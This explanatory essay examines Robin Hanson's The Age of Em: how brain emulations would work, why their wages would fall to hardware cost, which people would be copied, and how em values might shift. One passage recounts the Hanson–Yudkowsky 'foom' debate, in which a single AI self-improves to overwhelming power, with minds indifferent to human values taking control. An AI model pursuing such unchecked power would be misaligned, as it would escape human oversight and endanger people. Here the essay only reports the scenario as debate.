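# The values of emulated minds in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em, and whether their world would be good

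## The book, brain emulation and the dispute behind it

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the American economist Robin Hanson forecasts a society of "ems", short for brain emulations. An em is a computer model of one person's brain that thinks and behaves as that person would. In Hanson's forecast, ems take over nearly all paid work and soon number in the trillions. They work most of their waking hours for wages close to the cost of running them, and many exist for only a few hours, to finish a single task. Hanson thinks this world would be good and that most ems would agree. Several reviewers call this world a dystopia.

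Hanson teaches at George Mason University. He has master's degrees in physics and philosophy and a doctorate in social science, and he worked for nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. Oxford University Press published the book in June 2016 and a revised paperback, with four new sections and 18% more text, in June 2018.

### What an em is

Hanson explains emulation by comparing it to moving an old program onto a new computer. A programmer can watch the old program, guess how it works and write a replacement. The programmer can instead write an emulator, which makes the new machine look like the old one to the old software, and run that software unchanged. Hanson told John Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality* that the emulator works even if nobody understands the program.

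To do the same with a brain, engineers would need cheap enough computers, brain scans with enough spatial and chemical detail, and a model of how each type of brain cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. They would not need to understand how the cells together produce a memory or a sense of humour. Hanson thought all three would probably exist within roughly a century.

That ignorance matters throughout the book because people who copy a brain without understanding it cannot redesign it. They can make small tweaks, comparable to the effect of a drug, but otherwise they get the mind that evolution and one person's life produced. So ems keep roughly the range of human desires, including ones that no longer serve any purpose.

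An em also differs from a chatbot trained on somebody's letters. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for a model that produces a brain's outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail, and calls a model that only matches the outputs a "simulation". The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on a diary. It can imitate the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent one. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it has none. Hanson needs emulations in this strict sense because he bases his predictions of what ems will want on what people want.

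### How ems differ from biological people

In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander identifies three differences between ems and ordinary humans, and nearly everything in Hanson's book follows from them.

Ems have no natural body. They never need food or fall ill, and they can live in virtual houses as grand as they like. But they need hardware, electricity and cooling, which somebody has to pay for.

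Ems can also run at different speeds. Hanson calls an em that runs at 1,000 times human speed a kilo-em. A kilo-em experiences almost three years in one calendar day. He estimates that the cost of running an em rises in proportion to its speed over a very wide range, so an hour of an em's experience costs about the same at any speed in that range.

Anyone with spare hardware can copy an em exactly. The new em starts with all the memories and habits of the old one, and the two lead separate lives from then on. An employer who has trained one excellent lawyer can have ten thousand of them the same day. Copying pushes wages down towards the cost of hardware, and it is why an em might see the end of one copy as less than a death.

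### The method, and how far Hanson trusts it

Hanson assumes that emulations are cheap and asks what standard results in economics, physics, psychology and other fields imply about a world that has them. He combines the answers into one consistent scenario. Where the science leaves a number uncertain, he picks the most likely value or a simple one that makes the next step easier. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib, called the result "hard social science fiction". Hard science fiction writers respect the laws of physics, and Hanson tries to respect what social scientists know as well.

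Hanson usually assumes competitive markets and light regulation, and much of his forecast depends on this. He accepts that governments acting together worldwide could restrict copying and so prevent much of what he describes, but he doubts they could carry out the surveillance this would require.

The detail can be comic (Alexander found two pages on how ems would swear), but Hanson's stated confidence is modest. He expects his analysis to be useful in at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and in at least 10% without assuming that they hold. Together, the figures suggest that he gave his assumptions about a one in three chance, though he does not say this and both figures are minimums. According to Andy Fitch, in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Hanson puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast below one in a thousand. He defended the effort to Horgan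 by arguing that the future matters enough to deserve a hundred books, so any scenario with at least a 1% chance of happening should have one.

### The size and length of the em era

Hanson estimates em economic growth in two ways, one of which is based on history. In a talk also titled *The Age of Em*, he said that human economies doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Growth thus sped up about 250-fold with farming and about 67-fold with industry. A third jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months, and Hanson settles on roughly a month.

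The other route is manufacturing. In a passage Alexander quotes, Hanson estimates that today's machine shops and factories need one to three months to make machines equal to the ones they contain. Present economies grow far more slowly, partly because workers take two decades to raise and train. In an em economy, factories could make workers as fast as they make machines.

Two past jumps are a weak basis for predicting a third. In a 2017 reply titled *The Age of EM*, Hanson acknowledged that more data would be nice but said it would be foolish to ignore the existing data. The factory estimate gives the figure some independent support, but it assumes that builders can find metal, energy and land at the same pace.

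An economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year and nearly 17 million-fold in two. Hanson expects the em era to last a year or two of calendar time before something else replaces it, and he does not try to describe what that will be. Kilo-ems, which run at the speed he considers typical, would experience one or two thousand years in that time, and whole traditions could rise and die out among them.

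Fast minds have to live close together. A person takes about a tenth of a second to react, so a kilo-em takes a ten-thousandth, and in that time a signal can travel about 15 kilometres and back. Kilo-ems further apart than this would notice a lag in conversation, and an hour's flight would feel to them like more than forty days. Hanson therefore puts most ems in a few very dense cities, with cooling pipes filling about half the volume. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he leaves the rest of the Earth to humans, "at least for a while".

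Those humans cannot compete for jobs, so they live on what they own. Their investments grow with the economy, so their total wealth rises very fast even as their share of the world's wealth shrinks. Someone who enters the era with a salary but no savings is in a bad position, and Hanson advises readers to depend less on wages and more on other assets.

### Where the premise stands in late 2026

The scenario depends on emulation arriving before other kinds of AI can do most human work. Hanson wrote that when ems came, AI research would be less than halfway to human-level ability, which would leave a substantial period of high demand for em labour. He based this on informally asking experienced AI researchers how far their own fields had come in twenty years. They typically said 5 to 10% of the way. At 5% every twenty years, reaching human-level ability would take 400 years.

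Alexander objected to this in his review. Hanson had set aside surveys of hundreds of AI researchers, who generally expected human-level AI within fifty years, and, as far as Alexander could tell, had not asked any neuroscientists when ems might be possible. Alexander also pointed out that engineers tend to build a working machine before anyone can copy the living version. For example, cars do not run on artificial muscle, and the Wright brothers' aeroplane did not flap its wings.

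Alexander was right that AI would arrive before brain emulation. Companies have built AI systems that program, write and carry out research without scanning anyone's brain. No one has emulated a human or mouse brain.

Emulation research has still advanced. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the cost of reconstructing one neuron's wiring has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. They estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. No method has yet recorded the activity of any animal's whole brain at the level of single neurons and single electrical spikes.

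The most prominent work on brain emulation uses the fruit fly. In September 2026 Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete wiring map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, made with the Janelia research campus and others. The map covers more than 166,000 neurons, according to TechSpot (2026), and Google calls it the largest brain map to date. Six months earlier Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, had shown a model of a fly brain that makes a simulated body walk and groom itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) notes that the model cannot form memories.

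Enthusiasts soon connected the September map to video games, and some people online talked as if flies now lived in computers. Patrick Mineault (2026) replied in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, "We have not uploaded flies." A wiring map records how many connections run from one neuron to another. It leaves out the exact strength and delay of each connection and the electrical properties of each cell, so modellers have to guess or fit these. Mineault found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could trace did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The simulated fly that played Beat Saber had been overtrained on one song and made little use of its visual input.

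Compared with a fly's brain, a mouse's has about 500 times as many neurons and a human's about a million times as many. Max Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate that mapping a single mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for the images and another $7–21 billion for people to check the traced wiring. Better software should greatly reduce the cost of checking. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human emulation as "likely a few decades away".

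The LessWrong memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* discusses what would still be missing after a successful scan. Its author, who made many of the estimates with the help of an AI model, calculates that one em at human speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. On the middle figure, ems would be far from cheap, since all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026 could run only about 2,000 at human speed, or two kilo-ems by Hanson's rule that cost rises with speed.

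The memo's other concern, which bears more directly on values, is that an em's learning rules could be slightly wrong. Neuroscientists know fairly well how a neuron responds from one moment to the next, but much less about how connections between neurons change over hours and days as a person learns. An em with this flaw would probably stay coherent but drift away from the original person, much as someone might after years on a drug. If so, the earliest ems might not want what their originals wanted, and forecasts based on ordinary human psychology would fit them less well.

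Hanson was still presenting the scenario in 2026, when he gave a talk titled *The Age of EM* at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico. But he no longer seems to insist that ems come first. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he treats human-level AI and brain emulation as two routes to much the same economy, one that doubles every few months or faster and, if regulation allows, pays subsistence wages. He also treats AIs as descendants, arguing in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) that people today have no general reason to be hostile to them, just as they have none to keep everyone on Earth for fear that space settlers might one day outnumber those who stay.

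In his 2017 reply, Hanson said that the book's forecasts do not depend much on when the transition happens. That is fair about dates, but it matters more whether ems arrive before or after capable AI, because ems who arrive after it may find no jobs. The book's economic analysis would still apply fairly well if AIs did the work instead, since it mainly requires workers who can be copied cheaply. Its claims about character and values apply less easily, because Hanson derives them from how humans behave when they are poor, busy and heavily selected for productivity, and an AI trained in some other way need not behave like that.

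### Why the scenario still matters, and the older dispute

People can judge whether a world would be good without having any opinion on whether it will happen, so a forecast that probably won't come true can still show what they care about. Ems are unusually useful for this because they are so similar to us. A reader can object to a future of alien machines on the grounds that there may be nobody there to benefit. But ems remember their childhoods and take pride in their work, so a reader who is repelled by their world has to say which change makes it bad.

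Although Alexander dislikes much of that world, he gives Hanson credit here. Many people say they would accept whatever values their descendants come to hold, but he thinks they are picturing values a little more progressive than their own. Hanson's ems are more religious and more comfortable with hierarchy than his likely readers. The exercise is weaker for readers who doubt that a computer copy can be conscious, because they may reject the em world for reasons that have little to do with values.

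The dispute behind the book dates from 2008, when Hanson debated on the blog Overcoming Bias with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who has long warned that it could destroy humanity. Both men posted there at the time. Yudkowsky argued that a single AI system might improve its own design, use the improvement to find further ones, and go from weak to overwhelmingly powerful before the rest of the world could respond. They called this "foom". Hanson also expected fast growth, but spread across a whole economy, because single innovations are nearly always tiny compared with the economy around them. He kept this view in the book, where he likened the foom story to "a super-villain comic book plot". Alexander thought this criticism somewhat inconsistent, since Hanson himself expects civilisation to pass from humans to ems within a year or two.

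The 2008 debate was ostensibly about how fast and how locally AI would improve. But under either man's forecast, minds that do not care about what people care about now could end up in control, and Hanson is much calmer about that than Yudkowsky is. The questions are therefore whether the em world would be good, and whether Hanson and Yudkowsky's split over it is about what will happen or about what would be worth having.

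## Why wages would fall to the cost of running a mind, and who would be copied

Most of Hanson's claims about what ems want depend on their being poor, so his forecast of their wages comes first. He had worked out the argument two decades before the book, in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), when he still called ems "uploads". There he imagines an em who works as a contract lawyer and has no particular wish for more people like herself. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy would start with nothing.

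Hanson thinks the lawyer might well agree to be copied if she expected the copy to find its life worth living. The copy has her training and can earn a lawyer's wage at once. It could even start in debt, with a lender buying the hardware and the copy repaying the loan from its wages. So she has a minimum income at which she would agree, and she keeps agreeing to new copies while lawyers earn more than that. Each new copy adds to the supply of lawyers and pushes the wage down towards her minimum. By then many of the lawyers who held out for more have lost their jobs, and a large share of those still working are copies of her.

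Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. In recent centuries output has grown faster than population, and wages have risen. Caplan, who dislikes much of Hanson's book, conceded on Econlib that Malthus's model "finally comes into its own" once people can copy minds like software.

Malthus relied on the human drive to reproduce, and Bill Woolsey, commenting on Econlib, asked what would take its place and why anyone would want as many ems as possible. In Hanson's argument nobody has to want that, because profit is enough. The lawyer was indifferent to having copies, but a lender makes money on every copy if an hour of hardware costs less than an hour of legal work sells for.

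Hanson gave the resulting wage as a sum in io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*:

wage = hardware cost + (training cost ÷ number of trained copies) + whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete

The middle term soon becomes tiny as the number of copies grows. Suppose that training a lawyer costs $100,000 and that each copy then works for 10,000 hours. A single copy would have to earn $10 an hour to recover the cost of training, but each of a thousand copies would have to earn only one cent an hour. Wages then depend mainly on the cost of hardware and on whether ems will compete.

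### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, running an em costs $1 per subjective hour, and somebody has already paid for the training. At a wage of $5 an hour, employers want 4,000 contract lawyers, and they want 1,000 more for each dollar the wage falls.

| Hourly wage | Copies employed | Surplus per copy | Total surplus per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 3,000 | $5 | $15,000 |
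| $5 | 4,000 | $4 | $16,000 |
| $4 | 5,000 | $3 | $15,000 |
| $1 | 8,000 | $0 | $0 |

Suppose only one lawyer is willing to have copies made. If her clan decides as a unit, it makes 4,000 copies and stops, because more would reduce its total surplus. Hanson expected some clans to limit their numbers in this way, by not letting individual copies make further copies. Without such a rule, even a single clan would drive down its own wage, because a copy who paid for one more copy could collect most of the gain while thousands of others shared the loss from lower wages.

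Now a second, equally good lawyer agrees to be copied. Her clan can offer to work for $4.90 and place thousands of copies, each earning $3.90 more than it costs. The first clan has to match the offer or lose the work. Either clan can gain by undercutting the other until the wage is close to $1. By then 8,000 copies are working, and one more would not earn enough to cover the cost of its hardware.

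Two clans might agree on a price, but ten would find it harder, and Hanson acknowledges that his argument depends on this. The passage of the book that Caplan quoted on Econlib assumes that enough ems are willing to copy themselves and that they have not organised to avoid competing. Hanson also expects a few ems to let anyone copy them for almost any job. He explained in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (2012) that other ems could then charge extra only for being better than these freely copied ems. If a freely copied em did 80% as much legal work per hour for $1, nobody would pay the best lawyers more than $1.25, however well they organised.

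Wages would still fall even if most people refused to be copied. If engineers scan 1,000 equally good lawyers and 990 refuse copying on any terms, the ten who accept can fill all 8,000 jobs with 800 copies each. The wage ends up where it would have been if everyone had accepted, and the refusals affect only who does the work. To keep the wage up, the 990 would have to stop the other ten from being copied.

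### How close wages come to the floor

Hanson says in the book that by the time 1,000 scanned humans are competing for jobs and 1,000 useful tweaks are available, almost all wages will have fallen to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and its supporting utilities. Even if each copy had only one tweak, employers could choose from a million variants.

In the example, a factor of four would allow a wage of $4, not far below the starting wage of $5. A reviewer on the blog Bayesian Investor asked whether Hanson meant 50% above subsistence or 1%, and said the difference felt important. Someone, apparently Hanson, guessed in an unsigned comment under the review that 10% was typical.

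Some of the gap would pay for rest. Hanson suggests that ems might work 12 hours of each subjective day, but their hardware costs as much while they rest as while they work. If the hardware costs $1 an hour, such an em must earn $2 per working hour to cover it, so an em who needs less rest can charge less.

In the chapter *Variations*, Hanson expects computing costs to fall throughout the em era, and em wages to fall with them. This need not make any em worse off, because the lower wage would still buy the same hour of existence. Falling costs also mean the em population, measured by how much thinking it does, would grow even faster than the economy.

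Most differences in pay would disappear as well. Clever or healthy workers earn more today partly because there are few of them, and copying could make them as common as anyone else. Extra pay would remain mainly for jobs that require costly training. In a passage Caplan quotes from the book, Hanson reasons that if employers now hire few lawyers compared with janitors because lawyers cost more, em employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors.

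### Who gets copied

The best lawyer in a city today has only so many hours, and the clients she turns away go to the second best. Copying removes that limit. Suppose hardware costs $1 an hour and the best lawyer's copies charge just enough to cover it. If the second-best lawyer drafts 10% fewer contracts an hour, she has to charge 90 cents an hour to match their price per contract, which doesn't cover her own hardware. She may be unable to find work even if she is willing to live on the bare minimum. Ems therefore compete on the cost of each contract, which depends on how much they produce in an hour as well as the hourly wage they accept.

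Hanson concludes that most wages would go to the 1,000 most productive clans, each known by a single name such as "John". One thousand out of seven billion people is one in seven million, and the typical em would be about as elite as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. In 1994 Hanson thought copies of the first few dozen ems might fill almost all jobs, and in a 2012 talk he put the number at perhaps 300 humans. On any of these estimates, nearly everyone alive at the start would leave few or no working copies.

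Luck and timing would also affect who was copied. Hanson expects the first scans, which destroy the brain, to be of people at the peak of their careers, and later scans to be of younger people who can learn more easily. In 1994 he suggested that many of the first ems might be cryonics patients, people frozen after death in the hope of revival, because legal permission to dissect their brains might be easier to get. Early ems would gain experience and a track record before better-suited rivals arrived. He thought this advantage would be largest if scanning stayed expensive or if hardware was already cheap. But he accepted that a huge family of near-identical workers might do badly in trades that reward varied thinking.

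The same process changes what the population values. In the example, 1% of the scanned lawyers accepted copying. Afterwards there are 8,000 working copies and 990 people who refused, so 89% of the population accepts copying, although nobody has changed their mind. In this account, values can spread with little persuasion because a copy starts with all of its original's opinions, whereas parents pass theirs on to children unreliably.

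Hanson argued that human values already evolve in this way, but too slowly to keep up with a changing economy. Copying would make this evolution fast again. Lenders would speed it up further by looking for capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", who would be the most likely to repay.

Hanson expects selection to favour ems who invest in whatever pays best in the long run, including leisure if it makes them work better, rather than ems who live as poorly as possible. Ems who are reluctant to copy themselves would become a small minority. Those who copied themselves for pleasure would become numerous for a while, but they would earn a poor return and lose out later. Traits that go with productivity would also become more common, and Hanson's list of them includes religious belief and getting up early.

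The fewer people volunteer to be copied, the stranger the winners' values would be. If 1% of seven billion people agreed, employers could choose from 70 million and would give up little ability. If one in a million agreed, there would be only 7,000 candidates, and whatever made them so unusual would spread through the whole em population. The wage argument holds in both cases, but society would be much odder in the second. Hanson leaned towards the second case in 1994, when he wrote that few people who would make productive ems were then willing to work at subsistence levels.

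### What recent economics says about wages

Anders Sandberg, in *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, found the economic argument fairly robust whatever one thinks of the sociology. He expects radical growth if money can buy labour almost as directly as it buys machines, whether that labour comes from ems or AI. Economists have since studied the AI case in detail.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can do any valuable work, given enough computing power. One hour of some task takes either an hour of human labour or α units of computing power. The total amount of the task done is

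X = L + Q/α

where L is human labour and Q is the computing power assigned to the task. As computing power grows, computers come to do all the work that growth depends on. From then on, an extra hour of human labour is worth exactly as much as the computing power it saves. The wage settles at

W = A × α

where A is what one more unit of computing power adds to the economy's output, and α is measured on the worker's most computationally demanding task. People may keep some work that growth does not depend on, but they earn less than this for it, since otherwise it would pay to automate them. Wages thus stop rising while the economy keeps growing.

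This is essentially Hanson's floor. But Restrepo also proves that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before the technology arrived. To prove it, he imagines some workers moving to a zone without AI and producing as they used to. If they earned more there than outside, moving them would raise the economy's output, and in a competitive economy they would already have moved.

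That seems to contradict Hanson, who expects humans to be unable to live on their wages. The disagreement is probably about land and energy. Restrepo's proof assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce inputs. Restrepo accepts that the proof fails if anything else is scarce, because people in the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for it, but expects the damage to be limited, partly because AI would help to expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it did not, total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, though a worker who owns no land could be worse off.

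Ems would be poor in either case. If a worker earns only the price of the computing power they replace, an em has to spend its whole wage renting the computer it runs on, while a human can spend the same wage on food or anything else.

The two accounts also seem to disagree about labour's share of income, partly because they can classify much the same payments differently. Restrepo counts all income from computers as income from capital. He predicts that labour's share will fall towards zero, since the supply of computing power can grow enormously and the supply of human brains cannot. Hanson predicts that a larger fraction of world income will go to wages, but he counts an em as a worker who earns a wage and then spends it on hardware.

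Wages need not fall at first. In Hanson's early model, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, machines initially raise wages by making people more productive at the jobs that remain, but can later lower them by taking those jobs too. In Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the outcome depends on how fast automation proceeds relative to the accumulation of capital. Wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough, but they collapse if the complexity of human tasks has a limit and machines reach it.

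Ems would reach that limit almost at once, because an emulation that works at all can do whatever its original could. In Restrepo's model, the fall is gradual if computing power is scarce when the software arrives and sudden if it is already plentiful. In 1994, Hanson argued against delaying ems for a similar reason. Hardware would keep getting cheaper during the delay, making the eventual change more abrupt.

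### Whether bottlenecks would save the wage

Caplan accepts that copying would lower wages but rejects the growth forecast. In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* (2016), he called monthly doubling of the economy the book's "single craziest claim". He quoted the book's evidence that some 3D printers can print about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, a printer could reproduce itself in about five weeks. Caplan answered that an economy has hundreds of bottlenecks that a printer does not. Zoning rules alone could slow everything down, as could shortages of key materials or good locations. If ems were bad at even one crucial task, work would have to wait for humans to do it. He said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate.

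Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that someone could have said the same before farming or industry, and that people eventually overcame the obstacles that delayed both. He said the book describes what happens after such obstacles are overcome, and that cities and nations have a strong reason to try because the first to succeed might quickly dominate the world. Caplan answered on Econlib that monthly doubling means overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks", since bigger and faster changes run into more of them. He thought a one-in-a-million chance of such growth was generous, even if ems arrived.

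Hanson's reply shows that growth can speed up a great deal but does not establish a rate. He came close to admitting this in his 2012 talk, when a questioner asked whether such rapid change might tear society apart. He answered that how fast people can adapt limits how fast the economy can grow, and that he would have to predict slower growth if ems could not adapt quickly. Still, one in a million is far more confidence than a list of possible obstacles can justify.

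The dispute matters less for em wages than it seems to. Suppose a shortage of materials leaves only enough hardware for 2,000 of the lawyers in the example. Employers will then pay $7 an hour. But thousands more copies could be made to run on those machines, and competition for the machines raises the rent to $7 as well. The lawyers still keep nothing, and the owners of the hardware collect the extra $6. Bottlenecks would help human workers, because they do not need to rent a computer to stay alive.

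### Whether governments could limit copying

A legal limit would work differently, because it could spare existing ems from bidding against new ones. If the law allowed only 4,000 copies of contract lawyers and hardware stayed cheap, the wage would stay at $5 and each copy could keep $4 of it.

It would also make every illegal copy worth $4 an hour to whoever ran it. Hanson told io9 that minimum wages would have the same weakness, because the further the legal wage rose above the market wage, the more eagerly businesspeople would evade it with hidden copies of themselves. He thought enforcement might have to be draconian. He thinks a limit on copying would need so much surveillance for the same reason.

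That may overstate the difficulty within one country. A few hundred hidden lawyers would barely lower the wage, and the millions of ems needed to lower wages across a whole economy would use so much power and cooling that they would be hard to hide. Other countries are the harder problem, because Hanson expects that if most governments were cautious, the em economy would grow up in the few places that were not, and those places would soon dominate the world.

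In 1994 Hanson recommended taxing ems and copies instead of banning them, and giving the money to people who would otherwise lose out. In the example, a tax of $1 an hour would raise the wage to $2, leave work for 7,000 copies and bring in $7,000 an hour. After paying it, the copies would still earn only enough to stay in existence. Hanson noted that if each copy counts as a person, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich.

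Hanson's case against limits depends much more on the growth rate than his case about wages does. If a permissive country's economy doubled every month, its neighbours would have almost no time to respond. If Caplan is right and ems do not even double today's growth rate, that economy would take more than seven years to double. Other governments could use those years to negotiate a treaty or cut off the country's supply of chips.

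## Why ems would value work, religion and hierarchy

Hanson expects ems to value honour, order, hierarchy, religion, work and long-term goals more than people in rich countries do. They would care less about leisure, travel, sharing, consensus and variety.

Ems would work perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day. Religion and public ritual, which have declined in rich countries, would return, perhaps with more group singing. Existing religions could continue but would have to decide what to teach about the deaths and sins of copies. Hierarchy would be easy to see, because faster ems would have higher status and most ems would run at one of a few standard speeds.

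Hanson makes an exception for sex, where he expects em attitudes to stay closer to those of foragers than of farmers. Farmers were less accepting than foragers of sex before or outside marriage, but ems reproduce by copying, so sex can be left more to individual choice.

Hanson gives two arguments for these predictions. The first is that ems would be poor, and poverty changes what people value. The second is that employers would copy only the most productive people, who already tend to be married, religious, conscientious and emotionally stable. If governments kept em wages high, the argument from poverty would fail, but employers would still select for productive traits.

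### How poverty would change values

In *Two Types of People*, a 2010 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson described two kinds of person and asked readers which they would rather be. Type A works fewer hours, travels more, talks openly about sex, dislikes bragging and inequality, and wants everyone to have a say in group decisions. Type B is more polite and self-controlled, works longer at duller jobs, stays more faithful to spouse and community, believes in powerful gods who enforce social rules, and accepts authority more easily. Hanson based type A on what he had read about foragers and type B on what he had read about farmers, though they also sound like a modern liberal and a traditional conservative.

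Hanson argues that foraging habits still feel natural because humans evolved as foragers. Farming began about 10,000 years ago and required people to stay in one place, respect property and do tedious work. Genes could not change fast enough, so farming societies relied on social pressure. In a later post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that farmers came to believe in gods who punished wrongdoers, and that dense settlements could credibly threaten to cast people out. Either threat could mean death for a farmer living close to starvation.

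Richer people have less to fear, so as industry made whole countries rich, their people drifted back towards forager values. If ems are poor, the old pressures should work on them again. Hanson writes only that the em era "may reverse" the trend, and he told Fitch that the assumption behind it was "certainly questionable (but plausible-enough)".

Some support for the theory comes from before industrialization. According to The Age of Em's *Introduction*, rich elites in farming societies often returned to forager-like habits in leisure, art, sex and family size.

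Hanson calls people today "hyper-farmers" at work because they accept more ranking and more detailed orders than most farmers would have. He thinks they put up with this because their incomes depend on it. But many of them still hold liberal values at home, so ems might also obey their bosses without coming to admire hierarchy in general.

In 2013, Scott Alexander proposed a similar theory, that right-wing attitudes suit people trying to survive in an unsafe environment and left-wing attitudes suit people thriving in a safe one. Hanson agreed with much of this on Overcoming Bias, but he distinguished the specific norms of farming societies from a more general farmer attitude. The general attitude is that the world is harsh and hard to change, so people should change themselves to fit it.

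That distinction weakens some of the predictions about ems. A rule that helped a farming village survive may not help a team of software engineers. Poverty is therefore a better reason to expect ems to adapt to their jobs than to expect them to hold any particular farmer value, such as religious belief.

### What surveys of values show

Hanson's main modern evidence comes from international surveys of values. *The Age of Em* cites research which found that nations' values differ along two main dimensions, one of which runs from poor to rich. People in poor nations put more weight on conformity, security, marriage, religion, patriotism, hard work and trust in authority, while those in rich nations put more on individualism, tolerance, pleasure, nature and leisure.

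Caplan objected in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* that income and conservatism are almost uncorrelated. He thought it more accurate to say that rich people and rich societies are more socially liberal but more economically conservative. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that he had already cited studies showing strong correlations between the culture and wealth of nations, and had explained what he meant by conservatism.

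Hanson and Caplan agree about much of the list, since Caplan accepts that rich societies are more socially liberal. They differ more over sharing, which Hanson expects poor ems to value less. If richer people are more economically conservative, poor ems might instead want more redistribution.

Hanson is right to compare nations, because nearly the whole em population would be poor. But poor countries also tend to have less schooling and worse health than rich ones, and either could explain part of the difference in values. Unlike the population of any country in the surveys, ems would be highly skilled city dwellers who never fall ill, in an economy far larger than today's.

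Danger may matter more than low income. Nonindustrial societies that faced more disease, war, food shortages and crowding tended to have stricter norms and favour more authoritarian leaders. Ems would be crowded, but Hanson says they need not suffer hunger, sickness or unexpected death. The reviewer on Bayesian Investor thought it at least as plausible to call ems rich people with high living expenses.

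Hanson's explanation of farmer values relies on the fear of death, but he expects ems to fear the end of a single copy much less than people fear dying. This is a serious problem for the argument from poverty. He supported his explanation with experiments in which people defended their culture's norms more strongly after a reminder of death, but a large later attempt to repeat one of the best-known of them failed. Ostracism might still frighten ems, since an em that nobody will employ cannot pay to keep running at its usual speed.

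A later version of the theory avoids some of this difficulty. In *Staying Like Foragers*, Hanson says that weak selection between cultures has allowed people to drift back to forager habits. If so, ems might not need to feel poor or afraid, because groups whose culture made them more productive could make more copies and outgrow the rest.

The historian Ian Morris explains much the same history differently. He argues that values follow the amount of energy a society captures per person, according to the summary in *Fueling Value Change* (Ranalli, 2016). In Morris's account, as in Hanson's, acceptance of hierarchy rose with farming and fell with fossil fuels. But tolerance of violence fell at both stages, so industrial people have not simply returned to forager values. It is unclear what Morris's theory implies for ems, whose society would use an enormous amount of energy but divide it among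 trillions of them.

### What working hours show

The prediction about work is easier to compare with the past. Hanson says that men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week from around 1820 to 1850. An em working 12 hours a day would work 72 hours in a six-day week, near the middle of that range, or 84 hours in a seven-day week, which is above it.

Other figures are close to Hanson's. In estimates collected by Whaples, the average work week in American manufacturing was 69 hours in 1830, between 65 and 69 in 1850, and 60 in 1890. Gilmore, using about 4,300 observations from 120 countries and territories, found manufacturing weeks of 60 to 90 hours in the nineteenth century and roughly 40 today. Our World in Data reports that annual working hours have since fallen by nearly 60% in Germany and around 40% in the United Kingdom.

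So whole populations have worked em-like hours for decades. Income alone did not determine those hours. Around 1900 the French worked about 300 hours a year more than the Italians, although Italy was much poorer.

The figures are also little evidence of whether people valued the work. A 12-hour shift adds the same amount to the average whether the worker takes pride in it or hates it. Hours fell a lot as incomes rose, which suggests that many people had worked so long because they needed the money. Ems who resembled those people would work hard and wish they could stop. For ems to love their work, as Hanson expects, employers would probably have to select people who already love theirs.

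### How far selection would shift a trait

The thousand people whose clans would do most em work amount to about one in 7.4 million of the world's 2016 population. If productivity follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, each of them is at least 5.1 standard deviations above the average person, and the group averages about 5.3. A standard deviation measures how widely people vary, and only about 16% of people are more than one above the average.

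The effect on any other trait depends on its correlation with productivity:

average shift in the trait = correlation × 5.3 standard deviations

The table shows the result if each of the thousand people has the same number of copies.

| Correlation with productivity | Average shift, in standard deviations | Share of ems in what is now the top 16% for the trait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16% |
| 0.05 | 0.27 | 23% |
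| 0.1 | 0.53 | 32% |
| 0.3 | 1.6 | 73% |

If religious belief had a correlation of 0.1 with productivity, it would account for only 1% of the variation in productivity, and the link would be hard to notice in an office. Yet selecting ems for productivity would double the share who are as religious as today's most religious 16%. Two-thirds of ems would still be less religious than that, so selection this weak would not produce a uniformly devout society.

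The calculation also assumes that everyone is available to be copied. If only 1% of people volunteered, the thousand most productive would average about 4.4 standard deviations above the mean in productivity, and a trait with a 0.1 correlation with productivity would shift by 0.44 standard deviations. If one person in a million volunteered, the trait would shift by only 0.16, and the traits that made people willing to be copied would matter much more than those that made them productive.

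### Whether the correlations would hold

The largest uncertainty is whether a correlation found among ordinary workers still holds among people who are one in several million. There is a specific reason to doubt this for religion, because research described by IZA World of Labor links moderate religious belief with better health, higher productivity and more education. If moderate believers do best, selection would remove many of the most fervent believers as well as some of the unbelievers.

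Religion can also have opposite correlations with the same outcome among individuals and among societies. Macmillan Learning reports that religious people generally live longer, yet more religious American states have lower life expectancy and more crime. Hanson's two arguments are similarly compatible, because poor societies can be more religious than rich ones even if religious workers are more productive than their neighbours.

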